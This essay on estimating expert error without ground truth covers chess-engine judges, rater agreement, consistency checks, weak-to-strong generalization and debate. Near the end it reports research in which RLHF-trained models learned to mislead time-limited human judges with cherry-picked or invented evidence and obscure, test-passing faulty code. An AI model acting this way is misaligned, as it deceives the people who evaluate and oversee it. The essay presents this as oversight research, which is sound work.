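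Outcomes can also arrive too late to be useful. A surgeon may not know for 15 years whether an artificial joint will last, and by then the methods will have changed. For a recent operation, another surgeon's opinion may be the best reference available.

Errors are hardest to detect when all the experts make them. An endgame tablebase gives the result of every legal move, including moves nobody has played, but court records show only what happened after the judge's actual decision. Researchers could identify the judges' errors because some judges released people whom others would have jailed. If every judge had jailed a certain kind of defendant, the records would contain no outcomes for such people after release, and a model trained on them could not learn whether the judges were right.

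## Estimating expert error without a stronger judge

Researchers who have no tablebase, later outcome or stronger player to check experts against can still use a weaker judge, compare experts with one another, or look for answers that contradict each other. All these methods depend on assumptions about how people make mistakes. Those assumptions are most likely to fail for errors that experts share, which a model trained to imitate them tends to keep when sampled at low temperature.

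### A weak engine as judge

In *Computers choose*, Guid and Bratko (2006) tried to find out which of 14 world chess champions, from Wilhelm Steinitz to Vladimir Kramnik, had played best. They used the engine Crafty to analyze more than 37,000 positions from world championship matches. They scored each champion by his average loss per move according to Crafty, so a lower score was better. José Raúl Capablanca had the lowest score and Steinitz the highest.

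Crafty had a rating of about 2620, lower than many of the champions. Guid and Bratko argued that its occasional small errors would cancel out over so many positions. Riis (2006), in *Computer analysis of world champions*, objected that the study showed only which champions played most like Crafty. The method would rank Crafty first, and stronger engines would do worse the further they surpassed it. Riis also found brilliant moves that Crafty counted as mistakes. For example, Crafty scored a crushing bishop move by Garry Kasparov more than two pawns below its own choice and didn't list the move among its 20 best.

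In a letter that appeared with Riis's review, Guid and Bratko explained how a weak judge can still rank players correctly. Suppose every position has one best move and n inferior ones. The player finds the best move with probability p and the judge finds it with probability c. When either one errs, each inferior move is equally likely. If their errors are independent, the judge approves of the player's move with probability

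pc + (1 − p)(1 − c)/n

The first term covers positions where both find the best move, and the second covers positions where both choose the same inferior one. The table shows the results for three players when there are ten inferior moves.

| Player finds the best move | Approved by a judge who is right 90% of the time | Right 70% of the time | Right 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81.1% | 63.3% | 18.8% |
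| 80% | 72.2% | 56.6% | 17.6% |
| 70% | 63.3% | 49.9% | 16.4% |

Every judge ranks the players correctly. The formula guarantees this whenever c is above 1/(n + 1), the accuracy of a judge that picks moves at random (9% here). But the measured gaps between players are smaller with a weaker judge, so more positions are needed to detect them. For the gap between the top two players to be twice its standard error, the 70% judge needs about 430 positions per player and the 20% judge needs about 8,300.

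The table also shows why a weak judge can't measure how often players err. The best player errs in 10% of positions, but the 70% judge disapproves of 37% of that player's moves.

The ranking may no longer be correct if a player shares the judge's mistakes. Suppose the weakest player errs in 30% of positions. In half of those, it chooses the same wrong move as the judge that is right 70% of the time, and in the other half the judge is right. The judge then approves of 70% of this player's moves, more than the 63.3% for the best player. Crafty ranking itself first is the extreme case, because it shares all of its own mistakes.

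### Whether the champions' ranking held up

Guid and Bratko couldn't directly observe whether the champions' errors were independent of Crafty's, but they could check whether the ranking depended on the judge. Guid, Perez and Bratko (2008) concluded that the order of champions with clearly different scores was unlikely to change with a stronger program, a deeper search or more positions. *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess* describes the tests. Capablanca, Max Euwe and Steinitz, whose scores stood apart from the others, kept their places at every search depth from 2 to 12. Three stronger programs also ranked these players in the same order at every depth.

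Champions with similar scores sometimes changed places when a different program was used. Crafty rated Anatoly Karpov above Kasparov at every search depth, while the engine Rybka 3 did the reverse at almost every depth. Two versions of Rybka also gave average errors quite different from Crafty's. So Kasparov's score of about 0.13 pawns doesn't mean that Crafty would gain a pawn on him every eight moves, as some readers had supposed. In one position from 1914, ten program versions searching to the same depth gave evaluations from 0.35 pawns in Black's favor to 0.20 in White's.

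Regan, Haworth and Di Fatta, in *Chess Performance Benchmarking*, accepted that the outliers seemed established, but said that a judge weaker than the players needed more justification. They express the independence condition as a conjecture about variances. Measured against a better engine, the variance of the differences between a player's and a weak engine's choices should depend on

player's variance + weak engine's variance − 2 × covariance

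If players' errors are unrelated to the weak engine's, the covariance is zero, and the engine adds the same amount to every player's total, which leaves their order unchanged. A player who shares the engine's errors has a positive covariance and looks better than they should.

Regan and colleagues point out that an engine's designers may have tuned it on particular champions' games, and they suggest Rybka 3 and Bobby Fischer as a possible example. Guid and Bratko found that Fischer scored significantly better under Rybka 3 than under Crafty. This doesn't show that Rybka was biased toward him, because a stronger engine may rate more of his good moves correctly. Riis, for example, had found a winning rook capture by Fischer that Crafty counted as a mistake.

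Both sets of critics also objected that average error favors players of quiet games, a problem that a stronger engine wouldn't solve. Guid and Bratko agreed that Capablanca's score partly reflected the simplicity of his positions. When they estimated how the champions would do in equally complex positions, Kramnik came first.

A weak judge could therefore help a developer choose demonstrators, as long as their skills differ clearly and they don't share the judge's mistakes. It is much less useful for deciding which moves to remove from the training data, since Crafty would have rejected Kasparov's bishop move.

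### Calculating accuracy from agreement

Comparing experts with one another avoids the need for an outside judge. Suppose three doctors each decide whether the same X-rays show a fracture, and nobody knows the true answers. Doctor 1 is right with probability p₁, whether or not there is a fracture, and likewise for the others. If their errors are independent, doctors 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

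a₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Doubling this and subtracting one gives

2a₁₂ − 1 = 4p₁p₂ − 2p₁ − 2p₂ + 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

Each pair of doctors provides an equation like this, so there are three equations for three unknowns. Multiplying the two equations that involve doctor 1 and dividing by the third gives

(2p₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)

Suppose doctors 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the X-rays, doctors 1 and 3 on 66%, and doctors 2 and 3 on 62%. The right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so 2p₁ − 1 is 0.8 and doctor 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for doctor 2 and 70% for doctor 3. None of these estimates requires knowing the correct answer for any X-ray.

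However, 0.64 also has a negative square root, −0.8. Doctors who were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree with each other exactly as often. The calculation therefore needs one more assumption, such as that the doctors do better than chance.

*Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) uses a more general form of this identity for any number of raters. The covariance between two raters' answers is the product of two numbers, one for each rater.

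Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, had already addressed a broader version of the problem, in which medical questions can have more than two possible answers. Their method starts with an estimate of the true answers, for example from a vote, and uses it to calculate each observer's error rates. It then estimates the true answers again, giving more weight to observers who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize.

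This weighting can overturn a majority. Suppose five doctors who are each right 60% of the time say there is a fracture, and one who is right 90% of the time says there isn't. If half the patients have fractures, the odds of a fracture start at 1. Each of the five opinions multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, which raises them to about 7.6. The sixth divides them by 0.9/0.1, or 9, which leaves them slightly against a fracture.

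### When the raters share a wrong answer

Now suppose that in 10% of cases all three doctors give the same wrong answer, perhaps because they learned the same mistaken rule. In the other 90% they make independent errors as before. Their rates of agreement rise to 76.6%, 69.4% and 65.8%, and the formula gives the estimates in the last column of the table.

| | True accuracy if the 10% are shared errors | True accuracy if the 10% are easy cases | Estimate from agreement |
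|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 81% | 91% | 90% |
| Doctor 2 | 72% | 82% | 83% |
| Doctor 3 | 63% | 73% | 74% |

The estimates are about ten percentage points too high because the calculation treats agreement on a shared mistake as a sign of accuracy.

The middle column shows what the same answers would mean if the doctors agreed in those cases because the cases were easy and everyone got them right. If half the X-rays in each group show a fracture, every combination of the three doctors' answers is equally common in both situations, so no method that uses only the answers can determine whether the first doctor is right 81% or 91% of the time. A fourth doctor would add three equations and only one unknown, so the numbers might not satisfy all the equations, which would show that the answers weren't independent. But the mismatch would be the same whether the doctors made the same errors or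 found the same cases easy.

A few correct answers from another source would settle the question, especially for cases where all three doctors agree. About 19% of their unanimous answers are wrong if they share errors, compared with 1% if the extra agreement comes from easy cases. Checking 50 unanimous answers would reveal about nine mistakes if the doctors share errors, and probably none or one if they don't. Someone still has to obtain those 50 correct answers, but an operation or later scan that would be too expensive for every patient may be practical for 50.

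Estimating the shared errors along with the individual ones doesn't avoid this problem. *Agreement Rate Initialized Maximum Likelihood Estimator for Ensemble Classifier Aggregation* (2018) considers 13 classifiers, with a separate error rate for each classifier and for every group that might err together. That makes 8,191 unknowns, more than there are equations. An earlier method reached an answer by adding constraints, such as minimizing the dependence between classifiers. That constraint favors explanations with little shared error, whether or not they are true.

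Panels of AI models show how common shared errors can be. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared nine models' answers with known labels on about 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, or about 50, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. All nine were right on 29%. Just over half of the errors on the items all nine got wrong came from choosing "contradiction" too often, so the models shared a bias as well as a set of difficult items.

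Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten models that judged which of two responses was better. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of r, the average of their error rates is as uncertain as it would be with

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.206, which makes the ten judges worth about 3.5. Three leading models from different companies were more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, making them worth about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Choosing more accurate raters therefore reduced the number of errors but left a larger proportion of them shared.

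Hossain and colleagues could measure these correlations only because they had correct answers for the test items. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to identify shared mistakes before relying on a vote.

Dividing demonstrators into two groups, as Park did with Lichess accounts, can show that a pattern in their choices isn't due to chance. But the two groups may have learned the same mistaken habit, so their agreement doesn't show that the choices are right.

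### Estimating demonstrators' skill during training

Imitation learning can use the same idea to give better demonstrators more influence. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, describe a method that knows who supplied each example but not how skilled anyone is. It models each demonstrator as following the best policy part of the time and otherwise choosing an action at random. If a demonstrator's skill is s and there are m possible actions, the probability of an action is

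s × (its probability under the best policy) + (1 − s)/m

Training estimates the best policy and each demonstrator's skill together. Skill can also vary by situation, so the model can learn cooking from one person and cleaning from another.

The method beat competing ones in 21 of 23 settings. In one task, a robot arm had to put a square nut on a rod after learning from six human operators of varying skill. The method's average success rate across seven combinations of operators was 66.4%, compared with 61.6% for the strongest other imitation method.

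Beliaev and colleagues also applied it to Lichess endings with only kings and pawns. They divided the players into five groups by rating but didn't tell the program which group was stronger. From weakest to strongest, it estimated their skill as 0.921, 0.927, 0.930, 0.933 and 0.933. These estimates ranked the groups correctly, although the top two were almost tied.

As with Crafty, a correct ranking doesn't mean the numbers measure how often players make mistakes. The program had no access to the rules of chess or any correct moves, so it inferred the best moves from the same players it was evaluating. If nearly everyone makes the same mistake, the model treats it as the best move, and a player who finds the correct move appears less skilled.

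The method gives weaker players' choices less weight, so it can remove an error that only they share. But the same weighting would make the model worse in the endings where stronger amateurs blunder more often than weaker ones.

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, drop the assumption that mistakes are random. They treat each demonstrator's data as a mixture of the same two policies, one good and one bad, with only the proportions differing between demonstrators. Since the bad policy can favor particular actions, the method can handle a shared error as long as some demonstrators make it more often than others.

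The method learns to predict which demonstrator produced each action. Suppose two demonstrators supply equal amounts of data. The first follows the good policy 80% of the time and the second follows it 20% of the time, and both follow the bad policy otherwise. The first demonstrator will then produce 80% of the actions that are unique to the good policy and 20% of those that are unique to the bad one. The method can use this difference to sort the actions into two types.

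The program still can't determine which type is good, because swapping "good" and "bad" would fit the data equally well. This is the same ambiguity as the two square roots in the doctors' example. An expert resolves it by checking some of the program's labels. Pan and colleagues had the expert check five labels in their main experiments and found that checking just one worked about as well.

They tested the method on simulated robots, with six demonstrators who followed the good policy between 10% and 90% of the time. The method estimated these proportions with errors below 0.004. On one robot, Ant, it earned an average reward of 6,085, compared with 1,342 for behavioral cloning and 1,428 for the method of Beliaev and colleagues. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the new method also trained in the simulation, while the other two learned only from recorded examples.

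The results were less accurate when every demonstrator followed the good policy only 5% to 15% of the time. The estimation errors rose to around 0.1 in most tasks, about as large as the proportions being estimated. Before practice, only 43% to 79% of the actions that the program labeled good were actually good. Practice and relabeling raised that share to at least 88% in each task.

The researchers created the data by mixing exactly two policies, which matched the method's main assumption. Human players make many kinds of mistakes, and a player who avoids one kind may make more of another. If all demonstrators make an error equally often, the method has no differences between them to learn from.

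### Answers that can't all be right

A judge can detect some errors without knowing the right answer. If a forecaster gives a team a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of surviving the first round, at least one forecast is wrong. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) generalized this idea in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They choose questions whose correct answers must obey a known rule, then check whether the model's answers obey it.

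They first tested Leela, a chess engine far stronger than any human. Its evaluations range from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The table shows how often evaluations that should have been the same differed by more than 0.1 or 0.5.

| Change that shouldn't affect the evaluation | Differed by more than 0.1 | Differed by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling | 6.1% | 0.09% |
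| Playing the move Leela recommends | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two players' positions | 0.07% | Less than 0.01% |

If two evaluations should be equal but differ by 0.5, at least one must be wrong by 0.25 or more. Comparing them doesn't show which one. In a position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning, but after the move it recommended, the estimate fell to zero. The move was a blunder that let White force mate.

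Large failures were rare in randomly chosen positions, but a program that searched for them found up to nine times as many. Letting Leela examine eight times as many continuations cut the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, but some remained.

Fluri and colleagues then asked two OpenAI models from 2023 to forecast events whose outcomes nobody yet knew. They counted a failure as strong if it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

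| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances that an event does and doesn't happen add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise, or only fall, do so in the forecasts | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Under Bayes' rule, the chance of A times the chance of B given A must equal the chance of B times the chance of A given B. GPT-4 did much better than its predecessor on the other checks but only slightly better on this one. Repeating identical questions showed that randomness in the models' answers explained less than 20% of the strong failures.

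For legal decisions, the researchers used a model that predicted whether the facts of a case showed a human rights violation. They reworded the fact the model weighted most heavily, without changing its meaning. The prediction changed in 50% of the cases where the model had predicted no violation and in 7% of those where it had predicted one. In a separate test, they asked GPT-3.5-turbo to decide whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases (5%), it refused bail but granted it when they made the suspect's criminal record worse.

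The bail failures show that the model made mistakes, and finding them didn't require knowing what a jailed suspect would have done if released. But the low failure rate doesn't mean that the other 95% of decisions were good, since a model that refused everyone bail would never fail this check. Fluri and colleagues suggest that the model was fairly consistent because the records contained so few facts that it could apply a simple rule.

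### Why passing a check proves little

A forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance passes the tests for opposites, rewording and Bayes' rule. A chess engine that rates every position as a draw passes all four chess checks. More realistically, an engine that overvalues queens will make the same error for both players, so swapping their positions won't expose it.

Consistency tends to improve with ability, as the results for GPT-4 and for Leela's deeper searches suggest. But making a model pass one check doesn't necessarily improve its other answers. When Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong failures on opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those on rewording rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and consistency with Bayes' rule didn't improve.

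Contradictory forecasts can also be made consistent without new knowledge about the event. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) uses arbitrage, the possibility of a guaranteed profit, to measure and adjust inconsistent forecasts. If a forecaster gives an event and its opposite a 60% chance each, someone could sell the forecaster a bet on each outcome for 60 cents, with the winning bet paying $1. The seller would collect $1.20 and pay out $1 whatever happened. Changing both forecasts to 50% removes the guaranteed profit, but the event's true chance might still be 90%.

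*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) combines agreement between classifiers with logical rules to estimate their accuracy. For example, if one classifier labels an animal a cat and another labels it a dog, at least one is wrong. On four real data sets, the estimates came within a few percent of the true accuracy without using any correct labels. But two classifiers can satisfy every such rule and still make the same mistake.

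Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculated how much shared error can be detected from contradictions. They gave two language models pairs of opposing claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so if both models accept both claims, they must share an error.

Suppose that in 100 such pairs, both models accept the false claim ten times, and in six of those cases both also accept the true one. Both models contradict themselves in those six cases, so the shared error rate must be at least 6%. In the other four, at least one model accepts only the false claim, so its answers don't reveal the error. If both models accept the same claim in 85 pairs, including these ten, then without the right answers the shared error rate could be anywhere from 6% to 85%. Gorbett and colleagues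 prove that the models' answers alone can't narrow this range.

They tested 15 models on five data sets. After they corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models in a pair accepted. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors but had little consistent effect on how often both accepted a false claim.

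The test can also become less useful as models improve. A model that learns to give opposite answers to opposite claims will rarely contradict itself, but it may still choose the wrong claim in each pair. The guaranteed minimum then falls toward zero, even if the models share as many errors as before.

### Separating errors from aims

The X-ray, forecasting and true-or-false examples all assume that each question has a correct answer and that everyone is trying to give it. But when people choose actions, an apparent mistake may mean that they wanted something else. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, proved that mistakes and different preferences can't be told apart from behavior alone.

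We can model a person as a reward function, which represents how much they value each outcome, and a planner, which turns those values into actions, including any mistakes. An observer sees only the actions. Different combinations of reward function and planner could therefore explain why a chess player chooses a familiar knight check over a shorter mate.

| What the player wants | How the player chooses |
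|---|---|
| The shortest mate | Overlooks unfamiliar moves |
| The familiar mate | Chooses perfectly |
| To avoid the familiar mate | Always does the opposite of what would help |
| Nothing in particular | Follows a fixed habit |

All four predict the same move. Watching more games wouldn't distinguish between them, because the result holds even if the observer knows what the player would do in every possible position. For any behavior, someone can invent a set of aims that makes it perfectly rational.

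Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the third description, even though most people would dismiss it as far-fetched. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the player's moves. A computer program that can reproduce them needs only a few more lines to label them as perfect, perversely bad or aimless. A true description of the player's aims and biases may well be longer, since it has to include more than what the player does.

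An answer therefore requires an assumption about the player's aims, errors, or both. The tablebase studies, for example, assume that players want the best result they can force. This implies that throwing away a win is an error, but it gives no basis for choosing among moves that all keep a draw.

Another option is to assume a particular pattern of errors and infer experts' aims from their actions. A common model makes an action's probability proportional to e^(bv), where v is its value to the person and b measures how reliably the person chooses valuable actions. In the smothered-mate experiment, 23 players chose the knight check and 11 chose the queen move. Fitting the model to these choices would give the knight check a higher value than the queen move, by ln(23/11)/b, or about 0.74/b. This would mistake the players' shared error for a preference, and data from more players with the same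 habit would make the conclusion look more certain.

A narrower assumption can be enough to identify some mistakes. Rambachan and Ludwig, for example, did this by assuming that only certain facts about a defendant could affect a judge's preferences.

Researchers can also ask people what they want, if they assume that people's statements describe their aims more reliably than their actions do. Bilalić and colleagues avoided much of the difficulty by telling players to find the shortest win. If the same players had made the same choices in ordinary games, a preference for the smothered mate would have explained those choices as well as an error would.

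## Experiments in supervising a model more capable than its supervisor

A supervisor who is less capable than the model will sometimes approve wrong answers and reject right ones. Training on those judgments pushes the model toward the supervisor's mistakes, and measuring this effect requires answers more reliable than the supervisor's. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) therefore used tasks with known answers, with a small language model standing in for the human supervisor and a large one for the superhuman model.

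### Training a large model on a small model's labels

The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, first trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained a large model on these labels, mistakes included. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find its "strong ceiling", the performance it could reach with a perfect supervisor. The score is the share of the gap that the large model recovered:

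(result − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

Suppose the small model gets 60% of questions right, and the large one gets 90% after training on correct answers but 75% after training on the small model's labels. The share of the gap recovered is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60), or 0.5. A share of zero means the large model did no better than its supervisor, and a share of one means it did as well as it would have with correct answers. Weak-to-strong generalization is the degree to which the large model does better than its supervisor.

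Burns and colleagues thought this could work because a large model has already learned a lot about most tasks by predicting text. The labels only have to show it which task to do, rather than teach it the task.

The experiments used models related to GPT-4, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. The tests covered 22 sets of two-choice language questions, chess puzzles from Lichess, and reward modeling, which is predicting which of two chatbot responses people will prefer. Developers use these predictions as the reward when they train a chatbot.

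| Task | Share of the gap recovered | As the large model grew |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest models | Rose |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps | Fell |
| Reward models | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Stayed low |

In chess, a larger model had a higher ceiling but performed little better under a weak supervisor. As an invented example, suppose the supervisor solves 40% of the puzzles and a large model trained by it solves 50%. If the large model's ceiling is 65%, it has recovered 40% of the gap between the supervisor's score and the ceiling. A larger model that also solves 50% but has a ceiling of 90% has recovered only 20%.

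The number of possible answers may explain part of the difference between chess and the language questions. When a question has only two possible answers, a model that rejects a wrong label necessarily gives the right one. In a chess position with 30 legal moves, a model that rejects a wrong move still has to find the best one among the other 29.

Burns and colleagues found that a different method helped on each task. In chess, they had the small model label examples for a slightly larger one, which labeled examples for the next, and so on. This helped most with the largest models. It helped only a little on language questions and not at all with reward models.

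For language questions, the researchers added a term to the training penalty that rewards the large model for being confident in its own answer, even when the label disagrees. With the smallest supervisor and the largest model, this raised the typical share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. The term worked here because the large model's answers were usually better than the labels. But it strengthens any confident answer, right or wrong, so it would presumably also strengthen a popular misconception the model learned from its training text.

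Reward models improved by 10 to 20 percentage points when the researchers first trained them to predict the text of the responses, without labels showing which ones people preferred, but most of the gap remained.

### How much the large model copies

With unlimited data, a model that fitted the labels perfectly would reproduce its supervisor and perform no better. Zhang and colleagues proved the same limit for exact imitators. Weak-to-strong generalization therefore depends on the large model failing to learn part of what its training rewards.

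The large models learned some of their supervisors' errors. When the gap between model and supervisor was wide, accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before the model had seen every example once. Stopping at peak accuracy would have raised the share of the gap recovered by about 15 percentage points on language questions and 5 for reward models. But finding that peak requires correct answers, which a real supervisor of a superhuman model wouldn't have.

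High agreement between the two models is also a sign of copying. In the earlier example, the supervisor is right 60% of the time and the large model 75%. Suppose the large model correctly answers 95% of the questions the supervisor gets right and 45% of those the supervisor gets wrong, so that its accuracy is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 45% = 75%. If every question has two possible answers, the models agree on 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 55% = 79% of questions. A model that reached the 90% ceiling with errors unrelated to the supervisor's would agree with it on only 58%. Burns and colleagues found that agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, as 79% is higher than 60% here.

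Larger models copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that a large model may have difficulty fitting the mistakes of a smaller one. This is encouraging only if large models also have difficulty fitting human mistakes.

### Whether human errors are easier to copy

Burns and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to humans supervising more capable models. Their large models were not pretrained to predict small models, but language models learn from so much human text that they become very good at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes. For this reason, larger models repeated popular misconceptions more often than smaller ones in the original TruthfulQA tests.

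The chess network Maia-2 can already predict what a player rated 1500 would do. If someone trained such a network further on moves chosen by players at that level, the easiest way to fit the labels would probably be to play like them, mistakes included. The network's ability to predict better moves at higher rating settings wouldn't prevent this.

When Burns and colleagues varied the kind of error in the labels, large models did better with errors that were harder to imitate, though the confidence term could still help when the errors were easy to imitate. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. It finds that a large model copies fewer of its supervisor's mistakes when there is less overlap between what the supervisor can't learn and what the large model can. A model trained on human text has presumably learned many patterns in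 human error, so the overlap could be large when humans are the supervisors.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, for tasks with numerical outputs and under certain assumptions, the large model outperforms its supervisor by at least the amount they disagree. The guaranteed improvement is therefore almost zero for a model that has learned to predict its supervisor almost perfectly.

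*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that when the data differed from what the models had trained on, the large model sometimes ended up worse than its supervisor. People who supervise superhuman models may often face such differences, because they will want to use the models on problems harder than any they can label reliably.

One response is to rely less on the weak labels. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) trained a classifier to identify questions that the large model could answer by itself, and used the model's answers as labels for those questions. This beat the competing methods on three sets of tasks. Removing labels that look wrong is less straightforward, because it tends to leave the easy questions. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) therefore improves both the labels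 and the choice of questions, and on mathematics problems it recovered the whole gap for some models.

These studies used weak models in place of people, so they don't settle whether human errors are easier to copy than a weak model's. Researchers could test this directly in chess endgames. They could take a strong network trained on human games, then train one copy on moves by people and another on moves by a small network that blunders equally often. Checking both copies against a tablebase would show which had picked up more of its supervisor's mistakes.

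The other weakness in the analogy is that the large models learned from text written by people, which may already contain good answers to the test questions. If so, the models' ability would be easier to bring out than superhuman ability. To check this, Burns and colleagues had AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supervise a newer network that had learned from pictures without labels. The newer network did much better than AlexNet, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on having seen good answers.

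### Models that judge similar models

If people can't judge a model's work, another model might be able to. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the judge and the judged model make similar mistakes.

Their measure of similarity starts with the agreement expected by chance. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, which makes 82%. If they are in fact both right or both wrong on 91%, the similarity is

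(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

A score of zero means no more overlap than chance, and one means complete overlap. Goel and colleagues refined this older formula to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for the probability each model assigns to each answer.

They then had nine models judge, without an answer key, other models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, and the correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84. Accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges, so some of the higher scores are deserved, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although on a multiple-choice version of the questions the Llama model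 got 51% right and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

A developer who keeps whichever model the judge scores highest will tend to keep one that shares the judge's mistakes. Riis made a similar complaint about using Crafty to judge the world champions.

Across 12 pairs of models, the large model gained more from being trained on a weak supervisor's labels when the two were less alike, probably because each had knowledge the other lacked. But Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and Hossain and colleagues likewise saw highly correlated errors in three leading models. The most capable model available is therefore a less independent judge than it might seem.

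### Debate and critique

People can sometimes judge work they couldn't have done themselves if someone points out its weaknesses. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models*, describe several ways to provide this help, including debates in which models argue for different answers and a person decides, and "critic" models that help people find faults.

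Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two language models read a story and argued for opposite answers to a question about it. The judge couldn't read the story but could see quotations from it, which a program had checked against the text. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor the debate. For weaker models acting as judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

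*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters to compare debate with "consultancy", in which the judge hears from a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. A comparison with AI experts suggested that more skilled experts make judges more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy, which is worrying for anyone who plans to question one very capable model without an opposing one.

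In all these experiments, the judge lacked information that the debaters could quote. It is harder to help a judge who has the information but lacks the skill to use it. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had weaker models judge debates between stronger ones. When only the debaters could read the source text, judges were more accurate with a debate than without one. On tasks such as mathematics and logic, where the judge and debaters saw the same problem, the results were mixed. In an earlier experiment, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) showed people part of a text for a short time, and two rounds of arguments didn't make them more accurate.

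A chess debate would usually be of the harder kind, because both players can see the whole board and a weaker player has trouble working out what follows from it.

Critiques written by models have helped people find errors when they can check each criticism. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) found that people spotted about 50% more flaws in summaries when a model suggested some. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model to criticize code. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred its critiques to those of paid programmers 63% of the time. The model also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many real bugs as the model did alone, with fewer false alarms.

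### Approval without correctness

Developers ask people to judge finished work, and they also train models to earn people's approval. A model can earn that approval by being right more often or by making its mistakes harder to notice.

An invented example shows how the second route works. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and judges approve 90% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones, so overall approval is 65%. After more training, half the answers are still correct, but the wrong ones have become more convincing and judges approve 65% of them. Overall approval rises to 77.5%, and the share of approved answers that are wrong rises from 31% to 42%.

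In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward reflects what people approve of. Human judges had between three and ten minutes to evaluate each answer. The models became better at convincing the judges but not at the tasks. The share of incorrect answers that judges accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18 points on programming problems.

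The trained models learned to support wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the simple tests a judge would write. Nobody had asked the models to deceive anyone. The judges were short of time, and more careful ones would have caught some of these errors. But a judge much less capable than the model would have similar trouble even with plenty of time.

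Unlike an imitator, which copies errors that people already make, a model trained on approval can develop new ones that people fail to notice.

### Choosing among stronger chess advisers

A few chess players informally tested a similar problem. In *Deception Chess*, three stronger players advise a weaker one against a computer opponent, but two of the advisers secretly want the player to lose. In the first game, the ratings of the player and advisers ranged from roughly 800–900 to 1500–1600, and the opponent played at perhaps 1200–1300.

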